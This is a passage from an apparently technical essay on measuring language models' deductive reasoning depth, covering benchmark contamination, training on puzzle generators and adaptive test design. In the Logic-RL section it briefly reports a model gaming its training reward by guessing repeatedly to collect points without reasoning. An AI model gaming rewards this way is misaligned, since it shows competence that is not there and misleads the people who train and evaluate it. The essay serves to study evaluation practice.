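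A matched set of new questions can detect both exact and reworded copies. It can't detect practice on the same kind of question, because that practice helps equally with old and new ones. It also becomes less useful once its questions enter training data. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. This is less of a problem for deduction tests, because a generator can easily produce a new matched set for every model.

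### Changing names and numbers

It is cheaper to alter existing questions than to write new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with adjustable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. They tested 25 models, including these five:

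| Model | Original | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

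For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered versions. Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. One would expect this if models had memorised some answers, because only new numbers change the answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, but also argued that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

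The statistical evidence for the drops is disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average score on the 50 new sets with the original score as if the original were exact, but it comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses the Mirzadeh paper as a case study in the statistics of model testing. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the drops are not significant under this critique's assumptions, which they don't share.

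*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-examines 20 open-weight models, accounting for differences in question difficulty. It concludes that many of the drops are statistically weak and that dataset biases explain part of them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post about testing newer models, notes that people still often cite the original GSM-Symbolic paper. All the models in that paper date from 2024 or earlier, and even among those, GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when the names and numbers changed.

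Changing the names and numbers in a question makes an exact memorised copy less useful, but the solution method stays the same. A model that has memorised the method can still apply it to the new numbers without working out the steps itself. In a deduction question, new names usually don't change the answer either, so a model that recognises the arrangement of the rules could still recall that the answer was "true".

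### Changing the logic so that the answer changes

A small logical change to a puzzle can make a memorised answer wrong. Knights and Knaves puzzles are well suited to such changes. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ana says, "At least one of us is a knave", and Ben says, "Ana is a knave". If Ana were a knave, her statement would be true, which is impossible, so she is a knight and Ben is a knave. Now change Ana's statement to "Both of us are knaves". A knight couldn't say that, so Ana is a knave. Her statement must be false, so Ben is a knight, and both answers have switched.

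Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini on such puzzles, usually 1,000 for each number of people from two to eight. They then replaced one statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but fails to solve consistently after a change:

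memorisation score = (number correct − number consistently correct) / total

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 50%. An unreliable model can have a positive score without memorising anything. If it solves every puzzle with probability p, whether or not it has seen the puzzle, its expected score after a single change is p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

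The trained models scored about 50% on eight-person training puzzles. Unreliability alone cannot explain a score that high unless the changed puzzles were also harder. Scores were higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones, and they rose with the number of people in the puzzle. If deduction tests follow the same pattern, memorised answers will be most common among the deepest questions and will distort the depth curve more than in the example with 30% at every depth.

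Yet the same training also improved performance on new puzzles. GPT-4o mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally helped with puzzles that had a different number. A model with a high memorisation score may therefore still be able to reason, so a tester shouldn't discard its results altogether. Its accuracy on new questions is the better estimate of what it can do.

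Changing a puzzle's logic exposes memorisation of both exact and reworded copies, but practice on the same kind of puzzle may also help a model solve the changed version. Some changes also introduce a new difficulty. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell to almost zero. They suggest that the models kept assuming knights were honest, an error that has little to do with remembering particular puzzles.

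In deduction tests, a similar change is to delete a premise that every proof needs, as the RuleTaker paper did. A model that still answers "true" may have memorised the original question, or it may not have checked the proof carefully. Comparing its error rate on these altered questions with its error rate on newly generated questions altered in the same way can help distinguish the two explanations. The solver should also recalculate the depth after each change, because altering one rule can make a shorter proof possible.

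### Comparing questions from before and after a release

Questions published after a model's release can't have been in its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, came out between the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. It completed 6 of the 30 questions from 2024 but none from 2025.

Comparing accuracy in the same way is less reliable, because one year's questions may be harder than another's. With only 30 questions a year, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about ±18 points. A new question can also be a reworded version of an old one. Training data usually ends some time before a model's release, so questions published in between may wrongly count as ones the model could have seen.

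For generated deduction tests, the date that matters is when the generator became public, because the model may have practised on its earlier questions.

### When altered questions are simply harder

A drop in accuracy on altered questions doesn't always indicate memorisation. In the GSM-Symbolic results, Llama3-8b-instruct did as well with new names and numbers as on the original questions, so there was no sign that it had memorised answers. Yet adding one clause to the questions lowered its accuracy by about 21 points, and adding a second lowered it by another 25. Extra clauses usually add steps, and accuracy falls with more steps even for a model not trained on the test questions.

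Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped faster as they added clauses, which they saw as evidence of pattern matching. But the S-shaped curve used for reliable depth also falls slowly at first and then faster, and memorisation is not one of its assumptions. They also tested questions with irrelevant clauses added. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five are smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. This is a real weakness, but the original question didn't test whether a model could ignore misleading information, so the drop in accuracy can't show that the model had memorised the original.

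Even the versions with new names and numbers may be slightly harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the range of numbers to get enough valid combinations, and this produced more three-digit answers and fewer short ones. They argue that this matters little because the two models they checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But an error rate of one or two percent per calculation would be enough to explain some of the smaller drops.

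New wording can cause the same confusion in deduction tests. Older models' scores collapsed on Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because they had memorised the familiar version, or perhaps because the strange vocabulary made the puzzle harder to follow. Deveci and Ataman note the same ambiguity when scores drop on a new test.

A control group can help separate memorisation from added difficulty. If people, or models that can't have seen the original test, do equally well on both versions, added difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in other models' scores. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of check for GSM1k. If the control group also does worse on the new version, the tester can subtract its drop as a rough correction. However, a change that is easy for people may still be hard for a language model.

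### A contamination check on PrOntoQA

McGinness and Baumgartner ran one of the few contamination checks on a deduction test. PrOntoQA was new when they began their study in 2023, but by 2025 leading models could describe it when asked. The researchers replaced all the category names, properties and personal names in its generator, for example "animal" with "angel", and produced new questions. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own and three small models paired with an automated solver:

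| Model | Original vocabulary | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 89.7% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step-by-step prompt | 98.7% | 100% |
| Phi4 with solver | 100% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B with solver | 100% | 100% |
| Falcon3 10B with solver | 99.7% | 93.0% |

Gemini did no worse with the new words. (Its score of 89.7% appears as 98.7% in the paper's main results. One of the two may be a typing error, but there is no drop with either figure.) Only Falcon3 10B did clearly worse, and McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that it was the only one of the four models affected by contamination.

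Falcon's drop is weak evidence of memorised reasoning, however, because the solver did all the deduction. Falcon's training may have included translating PrOntoQA's usual vocabulary into logic, or the new words may just have been harder to translate.

Gemini's result is good evidence that its high score didn't depend on the familiar vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the model had never trained on PrOntoQA, because a model that can solve nearly every new question would gain almost nothing from memorised answers. The questions also took only one to three steps, well below the depths where Gemini might start to fail. Because the new questions kept the generator's sentence patterns and proof structures, the check couldn't detect training on PrOntoQA-style questions with different words.

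## Checking whether a model was trained on the puzzle generator

Newly generated questions rule out memorised answers, but a model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions from the same program. Since 2025, several groups have deliberately trained models this way. A tester who uses a public generator therefore has to find out whether a model's reliable depth reflects general deductive ability or training on one kind of puzzle.

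### How models train on a generator

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, a training program has the model write several answers to each question. A second program, the verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

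Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and four are correct. Training then adjusts the model to favor the reasoning that led to those four. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question under common versions of the method, because no answer is better than another. Training therefore needs a large supply of questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

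A puzzle generator can supply unlimited questions of adjustable difficulty, and a program called a verifier can check the answers. The verifier doesn't need to be able to solve the puzzles. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where the generator blanks out some cells in a full grid and the verifier only checks that the model's answer follows the rules.

Their system also sets the difficulty automatically. It starts each generator at level 0 and adds a harder level whenever the model correctly answers at least 90% of the questions at the current top level, with no upper limit. A tester would look for a model's 90% reliable depth in much the same way. A model trained this way has therefore already practised most of the difficulty levels at which a test from the same generator could measure it.

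The same features make puzzle generators useful for training and testing, so the same puzzles are often used for both. Xie, Huang and colleagues used Knights and Knaves puzzles to study memorisation in 2024. By February 2025, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues) was using them to train a model, and *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) and *SortedRL* (2026) later did the same. *AutoLogi* (2025) uses one method to make logic puzzles for both a benchmark and training data. New questions from a public generator therefore no longer guarantee that the task is unfamiliar to a model.

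### Reasoning Gym

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known collection made for both purposes. It has over 100 generators with verifiers, covering areas such as algebra, algorithms, graphs and games. Seven involve formal logic. Their settings control difficulty, structure (including proof depth) and style. For instance, the Knights and Knaves generator can call its characters sages and fools instead.

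Most generators have an easy and a hard setting for testing:

| Task | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 3–10 numbers | 50–100 numbers |
| Spell a word backwards | 3–10 letters | 5–20 letters |
| Rotate a square grid | 2–10 rows | 25–50 rows |
| Add and subtract | 2–6 numbers of 1–4 digits | 5–8 numbers of 4–6 digits |
| Split a string into palindromes | 5–15 letters | 5–15 letters |

"Hard" puzzles are usually larger, so the text and the number of steps grow together. In the last row, nothing changes between the two settings. These settings are therefore too coarse to give a depth curve, though a tester could choose intermediate values.

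On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the models without reasoning training, scored 41.5%. o3-mini's score was lower on the hard settings than on the easy ones by 72 points on code, 34 on graphs and 26 on algorithms. These models date from early 2025 and are well behind the frontier. Stojanovski and colleagues take the 22-point gap between o3-mini and Maverick as a sign that reinforcement learning produces new abilities, but the two models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning.

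Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on several tasks of one kind and tested it on another task of the same kind:

| Kind of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0% | 3.3% |

Each test had only 50 problems, so apart from algebra, these gains could easily be noise.

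Gains on other kinds of task were often larger. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 24% to 53% and the geometry score from under 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised the cognition score from 12% to 25% and the graphs score from 20% to 29%, but the games score fell slightly. Some of this may come from learning to lay out answers so that the verifier can parse them, which would help with every kind of task. Stojanovski and colleagues note that the model's rewards jumped early in training partly because it learned the required format. None of these experiments measured the effect on held-out logic tasks, which would matter most for a depth trend.

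They also trained two models on the math generators and tested them on ordinary math benchmarks. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, within the margin of error. On MATH, Llama 3.2 3B gained 1.1 points and Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7. The larger gain is hard to trust, because Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model had memorised many MATH-500 questions and that its score could rise even when it was trained with random rewards.

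### Models trained on other collections

Logic-RL shows how much practice on a single generator can do. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people. They awarded points for a correct answer and for the right layout, and had to tighten the layout rules repeatedly because the model found ways to collect points without reasoning, such as guessing over and over. They then tested it on puzzles with two to eight people:

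| People | Before training | After training | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 99% | 83% |
| 3 | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| 5 | 11% | 92% | 38% |
| 7 | 2% | 80% | 30% |
| 8 | 1% | 67% | 20% |

Suppose a tester measured difficulty by the number of people in a puzzle, although that isn't the same as proof depth. Guessing solves a quarter of two-person puzzles, so the original model's score on them is 32% after correcting for guessing. The puzzle size at which its corrected score is 50% is therefore below two people. After training, that size is above eight. A trend line would show more than two doublings, all from one short training run on the same model. The trained model also beat o1, a much stronger model at the time, on these puzzles, but that is weak evidence that it was better at deduction in general.

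Xie and colleagues report that its scores also rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two math competitions. These are relative increases, so 125% could mean going from 4% to 9%. Wu and colleagues found memorised questions from both competitions in their Qwen2.5 model too, so these gains have the same problem as the gain on MATH.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the Chinese AI company MiniMax, used a much wider range of puzzles in *SynLogic*. They built a collection of 35 tasks, many of which, including the web of lies puzzle, imitate tasks in existing benchmarks such as BIG-Bench Hard. They checked that no training question was identical to a benchmark question, but a model trained on these tasks would still be familiar with the types of puzzle they imitate. The table compares their 32-billion-parameter model with Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

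| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SynLogic-32B |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from SynLogic | 12.0% | 52.9% |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The difference is 41 points on SynLogic's own tasks and at most 10 elsewhere. In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one model on math and code and another on math, code and SynLogic, for the same number of steps. Adding the puzzles raised scores most on the tests whose tasks they imitated, from 18.5% to 28.6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and from 58.6% to 65.0% on KOR-Bench. Scores on coding, science and competition math rose by only one or two points.

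Enigmata, another collection from 2025, has 36 families of puzzles. *SAT-RL* (2026) reports that Enigmata's test set has 1,901 questions, including 180 logic problems: 60 each from FOLIO, Knights and Knaves and zebra puzzles. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on 161,213 questions from a corrected version of Enigmata and testing on 998 questions from the same collection that were not used in training. The score therefore mostly measures how well a model solves familiar kinds of puzzle.

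RLVE has the most careful test on unfamiliar generators. Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators, set aside 50 at random for testing, and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. Training on more generators made every model more accurate on the held-out 50. Even one generator can make unlimited questions, so the improvement must have come from the variety of tasks rather than the amount of data. However, the same team wrote all 400 generators and adapted many of them from programming contests, so the held-out tasks may resemble the training tasks more than another team's would. Only some of the generators make logic puzzles.

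Zeng and colleagues also used all 400 to continue training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a released model already trained on about 136,000 problems in math, code, logic and other areas. Its average score on six math, coding and reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.4 points. Further training on its original data added only 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computation.

Larger developers also train on collections of this kind. NVIDIA's report on its released model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many environments at once, using a large collection called NeMo Gym. NVIDIA has published the collection, so a tester can search it for a particular puzzle.

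But finding the puzzle there wouldn't prove that the model's score is inflated. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Spatial-Gym, a set of path-finding puzzles on a grid, raised a model's accuracy only from 2.6% to 3.6%.

### A lookahead of 256 in a small model

Huang and colleagues trained small models on problems like those in DeepRD, a generator by Rameshkumar and colleagues that can make questions of any depth. They used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, showing the models the correct next step of each proof. The models had to name that step without writing out any reasoning.

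Their curriculum started with short lookaheads and increased the maximum each time the model reached 98% accuracy on recent questions. Qwen3-0.6B trained this way reached 98% on new questions with lookaheads from 1 to 256. When trained with the same amount of computation but all lookaheads mixed from the start, it stayed at about 45%. The problems typically had two possible next steps, so 45% is no better than guessing.

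They then tested whether such training helps with other kinds of deduction, using a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained up to a lookahead of 48. They compared it with three others: the original model, one trained without the curriculum, and one trained only on ordinary instructions and responses. The last two used the same amount of computation as the curriculum model. These are six of the 14 tests:

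| Test | Original model | Instructions only | No curriculum | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, open-world | 40.3% | 47.8% | 40.6% | 54.9% |
| ProofWriter, closed-world | 52.7% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 67.9% |
| ParaRules | 43.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% | 55.1% |
| PrOntoQA, up to 64 steps | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 57.1% |
| RuleTaker | 67.8% | 70.4% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| JustLogic | 60.9% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 53.5% |

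The curriculum model beat the one without a curriculum on 11 of the 14 tests. Its largest lead was 14.3 points, on open-world ProofWriter, but its lead over the instruction-trained model on that test was about half as large. The original model beat the curriculum model on four tests, and the instruction-trained model beat it on six.

The ProofWriter gain also didn't grow steadily with lookahead. The model scored 41% after training to a lookahead of 8, 34% at 16, 39% at 32 and 55% at 48. Chance is 33%, so at a lookahead of 16 the model had lost nearly all its ability on this test. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might show quite a different pattern.

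The curriculum model scored 15 points higher than the original model on closed-world ProofWriter but 8 points lower on RuleTaker, even though the two tests use almost the same kind of theories. Better deduction should have raised both scores. The RuleTaker prompt included five worked examples and the ProofWriter prompt had none, so the training may have changed how the model responds to different prompts.

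A model that could look 48 rounds ahead on one generator's puzzles correctly answered only 55% of the open-world ProofWriter questions and 68% of the closed-world ones, though none of them is deeper than 5. The tasks differ, since the model had to give the next step on the generator's puzzles and the final answer on ProofWriter. But a trend based only on the generator's puzzles would have greatly overstated what this model could do.

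### Narrow practice or better deduction

Researchers disagree about what models learn from this kind of training. Xie and colleagues argue that their model learned abstract ways of solving problems, and Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that models gain transferable reasoning skills. Nwadike and colleagues warn that with enough examples of one type, a model may only be completing a familiar pattern. A model could also learn a verifier's quirks, such as which of several valid solutions it accepts. For two of Enigmata's puzzle families, the original verifier accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid.

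Both views predict a higher score on the generator used in training, so that score can't show which view is right. Their predictions differ for deduction problems from generators the model has never seen. If the model has become better at deduction, its reliable depth on those problems should rise too, and by more than it would after the same amount of training on something else. A further control, training with random rewards, would show how much of the rise comes from learning the answer format or retrieving memorised answers. None of the studies above reports all of these results.

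The results so far support a mixture of the two views. Logic-RL's model can't have solved eight-person puzzles by simple recall, because it had trained on puzzles with at most seven people. When Xie and colleagues changed or reordered the statements in the training puzzles, they also found little sign of memorisation. But learning a good routine for Knights and Knaves would explain both findings. RLVE's held-out results are harder to explain as narrow practice, because the model had never seen the generators used to test it.

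The SynLogic and curriculum results, however, show much larger gains on the training tasks than elsewhere. It seems likely that training on one generator mostly improves performance on that generator, while training on hundreds also brings smaller gains on others. All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so frontier models may generalise better.

For a trend, the size of the difference matters more than which side is right. Suppose two models come out a year apart, and their reliable depths are 5 and 20 on a public generator but 5 and 7 on generators that neither has seen. The doubling time is 6 months on the public generator and about 25 months on the unseen ones. Even if the newer model is better at deduction, progress looks about four times as fast on the public generator.

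### How to check a model

The tester should first search the developer's training disclosures for the generator's name, for collections that include it, and for the same puzzle under another name. The tester can also check whether the generator was public before the model came out. Many developers don't list their training tasks, so finding no match is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the generator.

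Secret generators give stronger evidence. The tester can write several generators that differ in their rules as well as their wording, and choose at random which to publish and which to keep secret. If older models find both groups equally hard, a new model that does much better on the published ones has probably trained on them or on something similar. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see the questions people send it, so the tester should keep some generators unused for later models.

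Testing beyond the trained difficulty can show whether a model learned a method that works on larger problems. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained Llama models on Boolean logic proofs of depths 7, 10 and 13, then tested them at nine depths from 4 to 28. The 8-billion-parameter model got 98% right at depth 7, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, but accuracy declined as proofs became more complex. A sudden drop just past a likely training limit would suggest narrow practice. This check is less useful for a model trained with a system like RLVE's, which has no fixed difficulty limit, and passing it doesn't show that the model can handle other kinds of puzzle.

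The tester should also change the wording and the rules separately. Xia and colleagues replace each variable in a proof with a random formula, without changing the proof's structure. If accuracy drops, the model may depend on familiar-looking expressions, although the replacements also make the text longer. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model could still have been trained on the generator's puzzles, because generators like those in Reasoning Gym already vary names and wording during training.

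Changing the rules is more informative. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, the tester could add a third type of person, whose statements are true only when the previous speaker's statement is false. A model that had learned only the usual routine would have to work out a new one. It's best to give the new type an invented name, so that the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave" don't interfere. As with other altered questions, the tester also needs a control group of models that are unlikely to have trained on the original version.

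Finally, the tester can compare a model's gain on the suspect generator with its gain on unrelated deduction generators, measuring both in doublings of reliable depth. In the example with depths of 5 and 20, the suspect generator shows two doublings and the others about half a doubling, so only about a quarter of the apparent growth carries over. About equal gains would suggest that the improvement is general, as long as the model hasn't trained on the comparison generators too.

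Puzzles written by people can provide another check. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,777 from an online forum, including 254 posted after the training cutoffs of six of the nine tested models. The best model, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a set of 255. Riddles and wordplay have no proof depth, so these scores can't go into the trend, but they can show whether a model that has improved greatly on generated puzzles has also improved on those written by people.

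If the ratio is well below 1, the tester should leave the suspect generator out of the main trend for every model. Dropping it only for the model that failed the check would mean comparing models on different tests.

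## Building tests with no fixed maximum depth

When public datasets are too shallow, or models may have trained on their generators, a tester can write a new generator with no built-in depth limit. The tester can then make questions deeper until even the best model fails, so no model's reliable depth has to stay right-censored. In practice, text length, cost and the type of puzzle still limit depth, and researchers disagree about what a failure at great depth means.

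### The design procedure

The tester first chooses a logic, which determines how fast questions grow with depth. In a chain of if-then rules, each extra level adds one rule. If every rule has two conditions that both need full-length proofs, each level doubles the number of rules, and a depth-20 proof uses about a million. Simple logics therefore allow much deeper tests but cover fewer kinds of deduction.

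The next step is to generate a proof of the desired depth and write the question around it. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2025) does this for arithmetic word problems. Its generator starts from an answer, such as "Sam has 19 apples", and picks an inference rule that could produce it. The rule might need three statements: Lucy has 27 apples, Emily has 8 more than John, and Lucy has as many more than Sam as Emily has more than John. The generator then derives the first two from further statements. Lucy has 27 because Isabella has 17 and Lucy has 10 more. Emily has 8 more than John because she has 19 and he has 11. The five statements that are not derived from others become the problem text, and the question asks how many apples Sam has. This proof has a depth of 2, and its intermediate statements provide a worked solution.

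The generator then adds distractors, which are irrelevant rules that lead away from the goal. DeepRD, the generator by Rameshkumar and colleagues, starts each problem as a graph of numbered nodes joined by one-way links. It builds a path of L links from start to goal, then adds false branches of about the same length from the same start. A solver could rule out a three-link branch after three steps, however far away the goal was. DeepRD also attaches extra nodes at random, undoes any addition that changes the lookahead, and shuffles the node numbers.

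Distractors can still give the answer away. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that some models trained to give direct answers to graph questions relied heavily on how many links pointed to each candidate answer. A tester can check for this by writing a program that always picks the candidate with the most incoming links. If the program scores above chance, the distractors need changing.

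Working backwards can be another shortcut. In the two-branch problems that Huang and colleagues made with a modified DeepRD generator, the false branch starts at the same place as the true one but never rejoins it. A solver that starts from the goal therefore never has to choose between paths. *GraphNIAH*, whose questions are about whether citations connect two scientific papers, addresses this by adding a dead-end path at each end of the true one.

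A solver should check the answer and depth of every finished question. A second solver is useful because the first may have mistakes. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Its engine and an independently written one agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations.

The tester also has to balance the answers at each depth and keep the same answer options throughout. In one *GraphNIAH* experiment, when asked which of four papers was connected to a source paper, GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly 68% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 72%. Adding a fifth option, "none of these", which was never correct, cut their scores to 14% and 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. If a tester had added that option halfway through a series, the first two models would have seemed to lose most of their ability.

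### Searching for the depth at which a model fails

Testing every depth would waste most of the questions on depths where a model nearly always succeeds or always fails. An adaptive search instead doubles the depth until the model fails, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the deepest success and the shallowest failure.

Suppose a model's true 50% reliable depth on a true/false test is 90, and the steepness b of its accuracy curve is 3. The tester asks 100 questions at each depth and counts 75 correct answers as a pass, since a score of 75% is 50% after correction for guessing. If every result matches the expected score, the search goes like this:

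| Depth tested | Expected score | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 98–100% | Pass | Above 32 |
| 64 | 87% | Pass | Above 64 |
| 128 | 63% | Fail | 64–128 |
| 96 | 73% | Fail | 64–96 |
| 80 | 79% | Pass | 80–96 |
| 88 | 76% | Pass | 88–96 |
| 92 | 74% | Fail | 88–92 |

The search takes 1,200 questions across 12 depths. A full grid with the same spacing of four, up to depth 1,024, would take 25,600 questions across 256 depths, so the search uses about 95% fewer questions. Climbing in steps of four and stopping at the first failure would take 2,300 questions, almost twice as many as the search.

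The final interval is less precise than it looks. At depths 88 and 92, the expected scores are within about a point of the pass mark, while the margin of error is more than ±8 points, so those two results depend largely on chance. It would be better to stop narrowing at 80–96, use the remaining questions in and around that range, and fit the accuracy curve to all the answers. Even if b is already known, the 1,200 answers in the table only narrow the reliable depth to between about 82 and 99.

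The search also assumes that accuracy keeps falling once the model has failed. A single extra test at twice the failing depth can check this.

Multiplying the difficulty at each level doesn't help if the generator has a low cap. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a test of how well models can edit other neural networks, triples the number of layers at each level of one task, starting from 3, but caps it at 24. The third level would need 27 layers, so it would already reach the cap.

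### DeepRD

Rameshkumar and colleagues built DeepRD after seeing reasoning models do well on NLGraph-hard, an older graph test whose average lookahead is at most about 1.8. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, scored 79% and 75%. Models had to give a complete path between two nodes, whereas in the original version of the test they only had to say whether a path existed.

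The released DeepRD data has 2,220 problems. Lookaheads run from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start and ten problems for each combination of lookahead and branch count. There are also plain chains of 2 to 1,536 links. Every problem comes in two forms. In the graph form, the prompt lists the links and the model must write out the whole path. In the proof-planning form, each link becomes a rule about a person with invented attributes, such as "if Alyssa is movo, then Alyssa is retil", and the model only has to name the next step of the proof.

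In the graph form, every model's accuracy dropped sharply and eventually reached zero. The reasoning models held up to greater lookaheads than the others, about 100 to 200, and all models failed at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The full o3 model, which was too expensive to test widely, solved 10% of the two-branch problems at lookaheads of 300 and 512, and none with more branches. More branches also make the text longer, which may explain part of their effect. At a lookahead of 800, a problem has at least 1,601 nodes with two branches and 12,801 with sixteen.

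In the proof-planning form, accuracy collapsed much earlier, at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, then settled near 50% with two branches and near 25% with four, as expected if the models were guessing among B options. Correcting for guessing with g = 1/B reduces both scores to about zero. Without the correction, a model that guessed on every two-branch problem would never fall clearly below 50%, and its 50% reliable depth would seem unlimited. GPT-4o had the highest raw scores but averaged fewer than ten tokens per answer, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it guessed more often than the others. With ten problems per combination, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ±31 points, so the guessing pattern is convincing only because it continues over many lookaheads.

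The chains involve no search, and the models did much better on them than on two-branch problems. Accuracy still fell on long chains, but all the models were nearly perfect when the links appeared in the order of the path. The models could evidently write out a long path but had trouble finding the next link in a shuffled list.

R1's written reasoning on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300 supports this. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link in the text. In 16 of 20 cases where it gave a wrong path, it had invented a link. A model's reliable depth on DeepRD therefore partly measures how well it finds facts in a long, disordered text. All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are far behind the current frontier.

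### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months before DeepRD, researchers at Apple had started a much more public argument about how reasoning models fail. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size:

| Puzzle | Task at size n | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, with no disk on top of a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
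| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river, keeping each actor away from rival agents unless their own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into given stacks | Depends on the arrangement |

The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size for every model tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o3-mini. On Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at about seven or eight disks. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then less near the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not carry out exact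 procedures reliably and that there might be fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiment. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the study scored models as failing when they didn't solve it. On Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, more than the study's limit of 64,000. Some models also said they were stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though the number of trials was small.

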